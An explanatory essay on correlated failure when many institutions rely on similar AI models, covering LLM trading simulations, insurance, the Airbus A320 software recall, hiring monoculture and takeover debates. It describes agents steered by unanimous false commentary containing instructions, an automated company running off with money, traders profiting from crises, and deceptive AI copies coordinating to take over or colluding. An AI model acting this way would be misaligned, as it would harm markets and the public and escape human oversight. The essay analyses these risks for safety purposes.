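The dilemma doesn't depend on prices, so it applies to AI models too. An insurer that replaces a mediocre model with the best one available may well make fewer mistakes but become more likely to make them at the same time as its competitors. Nagaraj and Lee reach a related conclusion about attacks that can spread from one firm's AI agents to another's. Each firm spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the harm its failure would do to the other firms.

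### Seven models and 64 trading decisions

Lo has since studied the same subject with AI models as the traders. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 64 invented situations in which they could buy or sell a share. The situations varied in how far the price was from the share's true value, how the price had been moving, how volatile it was and what analysts thought. The researchers asked each model about each situation five times and averaged the answers.

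They then divided each decision into two parts. The first is the model's response to the gap between a share's price and its true value. A sensible trader buys a share that is worth $120 and costs $100, for example, and the researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to such gaps. They call this part corrective because it pushes the price towards the true value. The second part is whatever the gap could not explain, and they compared this part across models.

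Among the 21 pairs of models, the remainders were more strongly correlated when the models were more capable, as measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' ratings of chatbots. Whether the models came from the same company made no clear difference. Kim and colleagues had found much the same pattern in wrong answers to exam questions.

The correlation matters because, as with the assessors' repair estimates, what the traders have in common doesn't average out when many of them act at once. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Eight independent traders would have reduced that to about 0.003, but with these models it could not fall below 0.010 however many took part, which is about the variance that two independent traders would give.

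The remainder can be correlated without any model making a mistake, because it includes each model's response to analysts' views and recent price movements. Two good traders might sensibly respond to those alike, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. Weaker models may also have answered more erratically, which would lower their correlations even if they had the same underlying tendencies. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six of the pairs. The two measures of capability can also disagree badly. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, was near the bottom on the test but near the top in users' ratings. The trend with capability is therefore suggestive, and it would be more convincing with several dozen models, including the strongest ones.

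### Good news and bad news

Next, the researchers put AI traders into a simulated market for a single share, which ran for 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 two-thirds of the way through. In each run, copies of one AI model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The price rose when traders wanted to buy more than they wanted to sell, and fell when they wanted to sell more. The researchers measured the average distance between the price and the true value, which they call the tracking error.

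When the agents had sound information, the market worked better with more of them, because they agreed on something true. For all three models tested, the tracking error fell steadily as copies of the model replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three by both measures but did worst, because it traded most cautiously when it saw a gap.

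In a further test, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was vague and mixed, the agents still kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders alone did. In a second version, all eight pieces claimed that the agents' estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. The tracking error in a market with only AI traders was then five to seven times what noise traders alone produced.

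At the jump from 100 to 120, an agent that believed the commentary would conclude that the share was worth between 92 and 96, and sell at 100 when it should have bought. With vague commentary, every order the agents placed moved the price in the right direction. With the misleading commentary, only 68% of the Gemini agents' orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Random traders do little lasting damage because their mistakes cancel out, but the agents kept pushing the price in the same direction.

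This result doesn't show that similar models will necessarily wreck markets. The commentary was false, unanimous and repeated in every round, and it included instructions, so the result partly measures how readily a model obeys the text it reads. A single agent would have been fooled too, but once AI traders took over the market, no trader was left who hadn't read the commentary. The experiment also had only one share, whose true value trading couldn't change, and no traders who studied the others' mistakes to profit from them. Ross and colleagues note that features of real markets they left out could make the effect larger or smaller.

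The market tests also support the paper's title less strongly than the 64 situations do. None of them mixed different AI models, so they can't show how much variety would have helped. The paper does separate what traders have in common into a part that comes from their model and a part that comes from their surroundings, such as the news they all read. Suppose that 40% of the variance in the remainder comes from the model, 30% from the surroundings and 30% from chance. Two copies of one model then have a correlation of 0.7, and two unrelated models a correlation of 0.3. Mixing models helps, but it can't bring the correlation below 0.3 while the traders share the same surroundings. In the simulation, the main thing the agents shared besides their model was their starting portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real funds start with different portfolios.

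There is also evidence that AI traders can be steadier than people. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a classic laboratory experiment on herding, in which each trader sees a private clue and what earlier traders did. The language models relied on their own clues more than human subjects had, and so followed the crowd less. Prompts that guided them towards maximising profit could still make them herd. So a population of similar models might be less likely than people to start a panic by imitating each other, but still be vulnerable to a false report that reaches all of them directly.

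### Testing the whole system

A supervisor who examines firms one at a time will miss most of this risk. In August 2007, each fund could have shown an inspector a sensible strategy with a good record. Ross and colleagues argue that AI testing has the same gap, because a model can do well on every standard test and still add to a risk that appears only when many copies act together. They propose audits that measure correlation across the models in use.

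In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the main economies, listed dependence on a few suppliers and correlated market behaviour among the main dangers of AI. A year later it found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring either danger. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models might take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis.

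In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the UK's financial authorities for waiting to see what would happen. It recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests. It also urged the Treasury to use its power to designate suppliers as "critical third parties", which would put their services to financial firms under direct supervision. The Treasury had held that power for a year without designating anyone. The European Union's supervisors had named 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, including the large cloud companies but no specialist AI developers.

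To capture what happened in 2007, an AI stress test would have to examine how firms' reactions to a faulty model combine, as well as whether each firm could survive it. The Bank of England tried a suitable method in an exercise that finished in 2024. It described a market shock to about 50 firms, asked what each would buy and sell, added up the answers and went back to the firms with the consequences. The firms' combined reactions made the simulated shock worse in some markets. An AI version could tell every user of a particular model that the model has overvalued commercial property by 20%. Supervisors would first need to know which firms use that model and for what, and many firms don't know this themselves.

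Designating a supplier should make it less likely to go offline or suffer a break-in, and it gives supervisors somebody to question. But a supplier could meet every standard for reliability while its model gave the same bad advice to all its customers. Institutions can also fail together because of AI without using it. Economists at the European Central Bank have warned that investors' money is concentrated in AI companies, so bad news about those companies could cause correlated losses, as Vedomosti (2026) reports. Changing models wouldn't prevent those losses, because they would come from holding the same shares.

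### Selling cover against other firms' AI

Insurers have a commercial reason to care whether failures are independent, since many sell policies that may have to cover other companies' AI mistakes. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. According to the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), it shows how AI systems that seem independent can share underlying weaknesses. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes the study's two mechanisms: concentration risk, which comes from relying on the same suppliers, and correlation risk, which comes from systems responding or failing in similar ways, even if they have no supplier in common.

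Correlation risk is harder to notice because there may be no outage to connect the cases. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) explains that the pattern may emerge only gradually, through claims, complaints, lawsuits and regulators' interventions at otherwise unconnected organisations. Discouraging letters would probably come to light this way, if at all, and even a thousand lawsuits could look unrelated if they were spread over several years.

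An insurer normally protects itself by selling policies in many places and industries, so that one flood or recession can't affect all of them. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms in 30 countries for up to $1 million each and keeps $50 million to pay claims. If 400 of those firms run the same AI model and a flaw in it leads each to claim the full amount, the insurer owes $400 million. A report quoted by Asia Insurance Review concludes that spreading policies across regions and industries gives too little protection when customers run nearly identical systems. Insurers could pay many times over for a single problem, Alexander Levi writes in his summary of the Zurich study, and the total could exceed what the insurance market can bear.

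The study can't show how likely that is. It rests on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and Business Quarter points out that it doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Zurich also commissioned the study, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. Claims so far give little sign of a crisis. Allianz Commercial, another large insurer, reports that AI would not currently rank among the 20 biggest causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Allianz thinks this ranking understates the danger, partly because insurers often record AI losses under older headings such as cyber or product liability. That is plausible, but it also means the records can't yet confirm or refute the worry.

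Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen considers AI operational errors insurable when they have clear causes and limited losses, but failures that hit many organisations at once much harder to insure, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He recommends narrowly defined cover, low limits and prices based on scenarios. In the example, a limit of $100,000 per firm would reduce the insurer's bill for the shared flaw to $40 million, which it could pay. The 400 firms would bear the other $360 million, because low limits protect the insurer without reducing the total loss.

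### What needs a market and what doesn't

The spiral of August 2007 depended on a shared market, in which one fund's selling immediately made every other owner of the same shares poorer. One insurer's discouraging letters don't affect another insurer's. The funds' strategies also still worked, so managers who could wait recovered much of what they had lost after prices rebounded on the Friday, but waiting won't correct a model's flawed objective. Stock exchanges can also halt trading for a while when prices fall too fast, and nothing similar exists for letters that nobody has recognised as harmful.

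Institutions outside markets can also affect each other through something they share. Ross and colleagues describe medical billing as a possible case. A hospital's AI system might learn to word its records so that insurers pay more, and an insurer's system might learn to find grounds for paying less. Each system could then respond to the other's claims or refusals by pushing harder. If most hospitals used similar systems, and most insurers did too, billing could drift far from the care that patients received. Both sides would be pursuing proxies, and each might look successful by its own figures. The researchers offer this as an application of their theory and have not tested it in an experiment.

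An objective can also benefit each user and still be dangerous when everyone's model pursues it at once. In a newspaper column on AI and finance, Martin Arnold mentions personal AI assistants that move their owners' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. Each owner earns a little more. But banks lend out most of their deposits, so if enough assistants withdrew savings from a bank in the same hour, it could fail even if its loans were sound.

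The worst case would be a model that gained from the failure itself. The Bank of England's committee suggested in its 2025 report that an AI trader rewarded for profit might learn that it can make money from crises, and then act to make them more likely. Profit would be a proxy that left out part of the real goal, a healthy market. One such trader might be too small to matter, but a thousand copies would all gain from the same fall in prices, and each one's sales would help cause that fall without any communication between them.

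## Is it safer to rely on one model or on many?

If every insurer bought the model that made the fewest mistakes, they would all buy the same one. Suppose the best model wrongly refuses 200 claims a year at each insurer and the second best wrongly refuses 300. If half of the 1,000 insurers chose the second model for variety, they would refuse 50,000 more valid claims a year. Customers would face these extra refusals every year in return for protection against a shared failure that might never happen.

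Using one model also concentrates the testing. Suppose there are 20 teams, and each has a 10% chance of finding a given flaw, independently of the others. If they all test the same model, at least one team finds the flaw 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If each team tests a different model, it finds a given flaw in that model only 10% of the time. Real teams probably look in many of the same places, so the true gain is smaller. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* makes a similar point about discrimination in hiring, which may be easier to detect when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm's ranking than when they result from many algorithms interacting.

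Finally, one repair can serve every copy. Aviation provided a good example in 2025.

### Six thousand aircraft in three days

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, reports that the autopilot corrected the drop after four to five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the US investigators' account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website.

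Suspicion fell on the two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, that help control each aircraft's movements. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the company's notice to airlines, identifies a weakness in one type of ELAC when it ran a software version called L104. Solar flares could disturb the computer and, at worst, make it move the elevators so sharply that the aircraft's structure might not bear the strain. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, confirms that a software update had introduced the weakness. Airbus listed that update as supporting a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard".

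On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, before each affected aircraft's next flight. EASA made this compulsory the same day. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 affected aircraft still needed the work. The US regulator, the FAA, estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that the job took three hours and $255 of labour per aircraft, though it had no figure for parts. The estimate also leaves out disruption to airlines. For example, the Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates up to 8 December, according to ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus*.

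This is close to the best result uniformity can produce, since one incident with no deaths led to the repair of thousands of aircraft. If airlines had used 20 different control computers, each with its own rare fault, an incident with one would have revealed nothing about the faults in the other 19.

But uniformity had also put the fault in 6,000 aircraft, which kept flying for the 29 days between the incident and the notice. The fleet wasn't completely uniform, either. The FAA's order covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, but only about 550 had the affected configuration, so most could keep flying while mechanics worked on the rest. The cause isn't fully settled. The US investigation was still open when Daniels (2026) reviewed the case in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still describes the computer's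 malfunction as a "possible contributing factor".

### What a recall needs

Before there could be a recall, somebody had to notice the problem, which was easy with twenty-two injured people and a flight recorder. The insurers' discouraging letters leave no such evidence.

The developer also has to want to make the repair. Airbus had good reason to, because a crash would have been a disaster for the company as well as for the people on board. The developer of the insurers' model has less reason to. Its customers are the insurers, who are pleased with the fall in appeals, and the people who lose money are not its customers. If it corrected the letters, each insurer would have more appeals to handle and more claims to pay, and some insurers might switch to a rival whose model still discouraged claimants.

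The repair then has to reach every copy. This is easiest when institutions use a model on its developer's servers, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew its sycophantic update. It is much harder when they have downloaded the weights. The developer can remove the file from its website, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines, and it may not know who has them. Some of those people will have modified the model and shared their versions under other names.

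Airbus couldn't repair its aircraft remotely either, so mechanics had to load the old software or swap the computers on each one. The recall still worked because the authorities knew who owned the aircraft and could ground them. EASA allowed an unrepaired aircraft at most three flights, without passengers, to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. Nobody keeps a comparable register of who has downloaded a model's weights. An insurance regulator could still order the insurers it supervises to stop using a particular version, which would protect most of their customers, but it would have no such power over fraudsters who preferred that version.

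Even a willing insurer might need weeks to switch to the repaired model. If it had fine-tuned the flawed weights on its own letters, it would have to repeat that training on the repaired version and test the result. However, an insurer with its own copy of the weights can refuse a bad update, while one that uses a hosted model relies on the developer to catch it, for example through staged release.

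### One bad model or one good one

Suppose that any model has a 1% chance of a grave flaw that testing has missed. With 20 models whose flaws are independent, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. The chance that all 20 have one is 0.01²⁰, which is zero for any practical purpose. If a tenth of each model's risk has a common cause, such as training data that all the developers used, the figures change to those in the last row:

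| | At least one has the flaw | All have the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1% |
| 20 independent models | 18% | practically never |
| 20 models, a tenth of the risk shared | 17% | 1 in 1,000 |

Which column matters depends on the hazard. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison gas needs only one model that will give them, so 20 models are about 18 times as dangerous as one. To bring the risk down to 1%, each of the 20 developers would have to cut its own model's chance of the flaw to about 0.05%. Correlation between the models' flaws would reduce this risk, because the flaws would tend to occur together instead of giving the poisoner 20 separate chances.

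When a doctor is worried about missing a rare disease, only one model needs to detect it, so the disease is missed only if every model misses it. This makes 20 independent models far safer than one, but correlation removes most of that benefit because the models tend to miss the same cases.

The doctor's protection comes with more false alarms. If each model wrongly suspects the disease in 1% of healthy patients, and their false alarms are independent, at least one of the 20 will raise a false alarm for 18% of healthy patients. Somebody has to examine all those people, and some of them may have an unnecessary biopsy. Using two or three models might be a better compromise.

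Many hazards lie in between. With the insurers' letters, for example, the average harm is the same with one model as with 20 if each model is equally likely to have the flaw. A country could sensibly allow only a handful of carefully tested models to give detailed help with dangerous chemistry, while wanting its hospitals to use several different models for diagnosis.

### Two firms and one ranking

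Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing one algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing goes badly wrong, and even if that algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate in its ranking, and the second takes the highest-ranked person left in its own.

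A made-up example with simpler errors than theirs shows how this goes wrong. Ann would be worth $100,000 a year to either firm, Ben $10,000 and Cal nothing. A recruiter ranks the three correctly 80% of the time and puts Ann last the other 20%. The algorithm puts her last only 10% of the time.

If both firms use recruiters, they lose Ann only when both recruiters overlook her, because the second firm can still hire her if the first makes a mistake. That happens 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time. Together the firms get $110,000 when one hires Ann and the other hires Ben, and $10,000 when they hire Ben and Cal. The average is $106,000, or $53,000 each. If both use the algorithm, they lose Ann whenever it overlooks her, which is 10% of the time. Their average falls to $50,000 each.

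The table gives the average value to a firm for each combination of choices:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | $53,000 | $49,500 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $58,500 | $50,000 |

Suppose both firms start with recruiters. Either can raise its average from $53,000 to $58,500 by buying the algorithm, because it becomes more likely to get Ann. Its rival's average then drops to $49,500, which the rival can raise to $50,000 by buying the algorithm too. Each firm has made the better choice for itself, but both end up $3,000 worse off than they started. Neither can fix this alone, since a firm that went back to its recruiter would lose another $500.

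Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the recruiters are, under two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is still better on average than its second, which makes an independent ranking worth having. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because good candidates are then more likely to be left.

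The conditions don't always hold. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under another, using the same ranking as its rival can even help a firm. The losses may also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms do about 4% worse with the shared algorithm, and in an example with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. A much better algorithm also removes the problem. In Ann's case, both firms would gain from sharing one that overlooked her less than 4% of the time.

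*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much welfare can be lost in a related hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk". Raghavan has become less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, he and the philosopher Brian Hedden suggest combining many different algorithms into one that everybody uses. If a joint system put Ann first whenever either recruiter did, it would overlook her only 4% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether firms could build such a system, since rivals would have to pool the judgements they compete with.

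### What applicants get out of it

Kleinberg and Raghavan count only what the firms gain. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, also consider the applicants, in a market with many firms and a fixed number of jobs. Each firm estimates an applicant's true value with some random error. In a monoculture, all the firms make the same error about an applicant; otherwise, each makes its own. Every firm makes offers to applicants whose estimated value is above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best.

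If the firms' errors are independent, an applicant needs only one estimate above the cutoff to be hired. With enough firms, an applicant's highest estimate becomes a reliable guide to her ability, as long as very large errors are rare enough. The firms then hire almost exactly the people they would have chosen with perfect information, even if each firm's own estimates are poor. If the firms share one estimate, some strong applicants are rejected everywhere and some weak ones are hired. Peng and Garg find a larger advantage for variety here than Kleinberg and Raghavan did.

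Applicants, by contrast, do better on average in the monoculture. When all firms share an estimate, an applicant who is above the cutoff at one firm is above it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. The number of jobs is fixed, so the number of people without one stays the same. A strong applicant might still prefer firms to use different estimates, because she would then be almost certain to get some job, while a shared estimate could leave her with none.

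A shared estimate also reduces the advantage of people who can apply to many firms. Each extra application is another chance to be lucky when firms' estimates are independent, but when firms share an estimate, an applicant rejected by one gains nothing by applying to another with the same cutoff.

Hedden and Raghavan use the fixed number of jobs to answer a common fear about exclusion. Suppose 100 people apply to 90 firms with one job each. The same ten people seem much less likely to rank in the bottom ten at every firm if the firms use 90 different algorithms than if they share one, but people can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. If every firm's algorithm ranked a candidate second, behind a different person each time, she could still end up without a job.

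These results may carry over to university places, but not to the insurers. Paying one valid claim doesn't prevent another from being paid, so a model that wrongly refuses more claims leaves more people unpaid. The homeowner also can't claim for her damaged roof from another insurer, because only one sold her the policy. Peng and Garg also assume that the errors are random. They point out that their results don't address the worry that a shared algorithm could spread a bias against a particular group.

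### Choosing a backup by its mistakes

An insurer that decides it needs a second model shouldn't choose it by brand or by test score alone. Suppose its present model decides 5% of claims wrongly. Model B is also wrong on 5% of claims, but repeats 70% of the present model's mistakes. Model C is wrong on 8% and repeats only 30% of them. If people settle every disagreement between the two models correctly, the mistakes that remain are those both models make:

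with B: 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5% of claims

with C: 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5% of claims

Although C is a worse model than B, it is the better backup. It also costs more to use. The present model disagrees with B on 3% of claims and with C on 10%, so the insurer would need more than three times as many people to settle the disagreements with C.

To find out which models share its present model's mistakes, the insurer would first need a sample of those mistakes. Collecting 100 would mean investigating about 2,000 claims from scratch. At $200 each, the investigations would cost $400,000, and the result could be out of date after the next update. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* suggests that a cheaper measure, such as comparing compressed samples of the models' writing, might narrow the list of candidates first. A group of insurers could also share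 the cost, provided they didn't all then buy the same backup.

### Training models to fail apart

A developer could instead try to train several models that fail on different cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how far this is possible with one set of training data in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. They want models that are each accurate and rarely all wrong about the same person.

Whether many models are safer than one depends on where their mistakes come from. Some mistakes come from chance in the training process, such as a random starting point. Training again on the same data with new random choices may then give a model that gets the case right. Other mistakes come from gaps in the data, which retraining on the same data can't fix. Suppose that one claimant in 1,000 has an unusual kind of house. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 past claims includes no such house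 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it includes none, every model trained on that sample will have the same gap. With 5,000 claims the chance falls to 0.7%, and with 7,000 to 0.09%. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems, no training method can remove this need for extra data.

They also suggest training two models on different halves of the data. Each may be weaker than a model trained on all of it, but the two may be less likely to fail together than two copies of that model. This wouldn't help with the unusual houses. With 2,000 claims, the chance that neither half includes an unusual house is 14%, the same as for the undivided data, while each model's own chance of never having seen one rises from 14% to 37%. Any gain has to come from cases where the data fit several answers and the two models learn different ones.

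Cohen and colleagues' proofs cover yes-or-no decisions, and they leave text-writing models and models with a shared pre-trained base to future work. They also assume that the training data contain the right answers. Two models trained on different halves of the insurers' records could still share a flawed objective if the developer rewarded both for drawing few appeals. To get models with different objectives, the developer would have to vary what it rewards. For example, it could train one model on appeals and another on whether claimants with good claims were eventually paid, though the second outcome is slower and more expensive to measure.

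### Keeping people who can do the work

The Airbus recall was quick partly because the aircraft could safely go back to the previous software. An institution might keep an older AI model as a similar fallback. But if the flaw came from a reward that the developer had used for years, the older model probably has it too. People who have kept in practice at the job are a more independent fallback.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a week, and its staff decide a randomly chosen tenth of them without seeing the model's answer. If a decision costs $50 when a person makes it and $5 when the model does, this adds $45 for each of 5,200 claims, or $234,000 a year. The staff will also make mistakes, possibly more than the model would have made on the same claims. In return, the insurer keeps people who know how to investigate a claim, and it can regularly compare the claims they handle with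 those the model handles, which could expose the discouraging letters.

However, staff who handle a tenth of the claims could not replace the model. If the insurer had to switch it off for four weeks, the staff would decide 800 of the 4,000 claims that came in, even at double their usual pace. They would have to start with the families who couldn't live in their homes and make the others wait. Keeping enough staff to handle every claim would cancel most of the saving that led the insurer to use AI.

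Hiring temporary claims handlers is a reasonable backup plan for an insurer whose model fails alone. But if 1,000 insurers each plan to hire 20 people from the same agencies, and those agencies have 5,000 people in total, three quarters of the jobs will go unfilled when all the models fail in the same week.

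## Could correlated failure turn a gamed proxy into a catastrophe?

Many people who accept that AI models game proxies expect that when a model exploits a gap in its reward and somebody gets hurt, people will complain and an institution will repair the damage. For example, if every insurer in a country had to switch off its model in the same week, families might wait months for money to repair their homes. But banks, courts and hospitals would still be open, and the insurers would eventually work through the claims.

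People who worry about correlated failure reply that repair depends on noticing the damage and on having enough left that still works. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many important institutions rely on models with the same flaw.
2. The flaw makes them all fail at once, or does harm for years without anybody noticing.
3. No independent backup has the capacity to take over.
4. The combined harm is more than society can repair.

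Any of these could be false even if the ones before it are true. If each had a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would be true with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the steps aren't independent, because heavy reliance on a few models would make all of them more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that society comes to rely on AI in this way. Suppose too that each step has a 90% chance of being true if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four are true is

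½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33

or 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show why somebody who finds each step doubtful can't dismiss the argument just by multiplying the doubts.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described a "correlated automation failure" from which society could not recover. In the first of his account's two parts, most of the harm comes from a gamed proxy.

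In that part, AI makes it much easier to reach goals that people can measure than goals they care about. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime, or by suppressing complaints and giving people a false sense of security. Suppressing complaints is much like what the insurers' model does with appeals. Christiano expects people to cope for a while by improving the proxies and restricting the worst abuses. Eventually this work becomes too complicated for human reasoning and AI systems take it over, but they also pursue something easy to measure. People do get richer for a time, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

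The second part concerns systems that seek influence. Training selects for behavior that scores well, and a system that sought influence would score well because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to expect them is that influence is useful for many different goals. But training changes a model gradually, so a model might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

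At first these systems would do useful work. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company ran off with money. People would broadly understand the danger, but prevention would be expensive and they might wait for a clear warning. If they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

Once society had become too dependent on the systems to recover from a widespread failure, the systems would gain more from controlling what came afterwards than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail in response to a local shock, enlarging the disturbance and pushing other systems further from the conditions they had met in training. Those systems would then fail too, and frightened people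 would make things worse.

This account combines a local shock, a cascade and systems that seek influence. It doesn't require copies, since Christiano never says that the systems share weights. But copies could make it more likely that no medium-sized failures occur as warnings. Suppose that 100 automated systems depend on one another, and that each keeps working until ten others have failed. A shock that knocks out nine goes no further, while one that knocks out ten brings down all 100, so nobody ever sees 30 or 50 fail. Now suppose instead that the systems' breaking points are spread evenly between 0 and 200 failures, so that half of them would keep working however many others failed. Shocks that knock out 10, 20 and 40 systems then end with about 18, 33 and 57 failures. People who had seen those smaller cascades would know much more about what a larger shock could do.

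### Would anything fail early enough to warn people?

Hubinger had expected models to stay about equally aligned however institutions fine-tuned them, and in 2020 he took the worry about warnings further. The first advanced AI system might be deceptive, meaning that it behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. If its developers miss this, its copies and close relatives will probably have the same hidden goal. Hubinger expected these systems to coordinate easily and to stop behaving as intended either all at once or not at all. They could wait until nobody was able to undo the result.

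If AI systems were more varied, a deceptive system might face replacement by one with different goals. It would then have a reason to act early, even with poor odds, and people could learn from its failure. A copy has much less reason to hurry, because its replacement will probably pursue the same goal. Another participant in the discussion compared this to a mutiny, in which the sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may get no warning.

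Shah replied that failures of many kinds would still come first. A model too incompetent to have a real plan might do something that made the danger obvious. Another might try to deceive somebody and get caught, or take a desperate gamble because it was about to be replaced. A researcher or another AI system might expose the deception. Shah thought similarity between models made only exposure by another AI system less likely. He also pointed out that people deceive each other about small things without waiting until they can take over the world. An AI system might likewise talk a chief executive into handing over a company's money.

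Hubinger answered that a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle, and that copies have less reason to gamble. He and Shah also used "warning" differently. Hubinger meant obvious real-world harm from a model in use, while Shah included anything that could convince experts, such as a laboratory discovery. Hubinger agreed that similarity wouldn't make laboratory discoveries much less likely. Shah agreed that the first attempt to take over the world might succeed, but he expected people to have seen lesser deceptions by then.

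What has happened since fits Shah's expectation better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved very much alike, as Hubinger would have predicted, but they had left signs for weeks beforehand. The randomness in how models produce text should also help. Suppose that 1,000 copies share a plan, and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance per month of doing something that gives it away. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

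1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

so running many copies makes a secret harder to keep. The protection depends on the copies making slips, however. If a more capable model slipped only once in a million months, the chance would be about 1%.

The insurers' model has no secret plan, but its letters still wouldn't alert anyone to the problem, because they reduce the appeals that would have revealed it. The warning on Shah's list most likely to help is exposure by a person, who would have to look for the problem deliberately.

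### Why varied systems need not work together

Hubinger's scenario depends on the systems cooperating. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had questioned this a year earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he objected to treating very capable AI as though it had to be a single mind with a goal. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of that report, he notes that stories of AI takeover usually set weak humans against a united group of machines. He asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish system, and answers that people can readily avoid collusion among systems that only answer questions.

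A simple calculation shows why variety would help. Suppose that a plot among ten systems fails if any of them reveals it, and that each has a 20% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that none reveals it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the ten are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 80%. An institution that runs copies of one model therefore can't draw much reassurance from Drexler's argument.

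Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, doubted that even variety among AI systems would be enough. He argued that if 20 systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, people shouldn't expect to prevent it with incentives they design. Drexler thought that dismissing a promising approach on such general grounds would require something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have one, and he accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate. Their disagreement is mostly about systems far more capable than people.

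Correlated failure doesn't need cooperation, though. Ten very different models that would never collude could still all discourage appeals if their developers had rewarded them for the same thing.

### The case for expecting repair

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives reasons to expect institutions to cope. They think AI may prove as important as electricity but will spread through the economy just as slowly, over decades. American factories had to reorganise their whole layout before electric power made them much more productive, and the gains took nearly 40 years to appear in the statistics.

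They expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, including in insurance and criminal justice, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that testers can easily miss how a complicated model will fail. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

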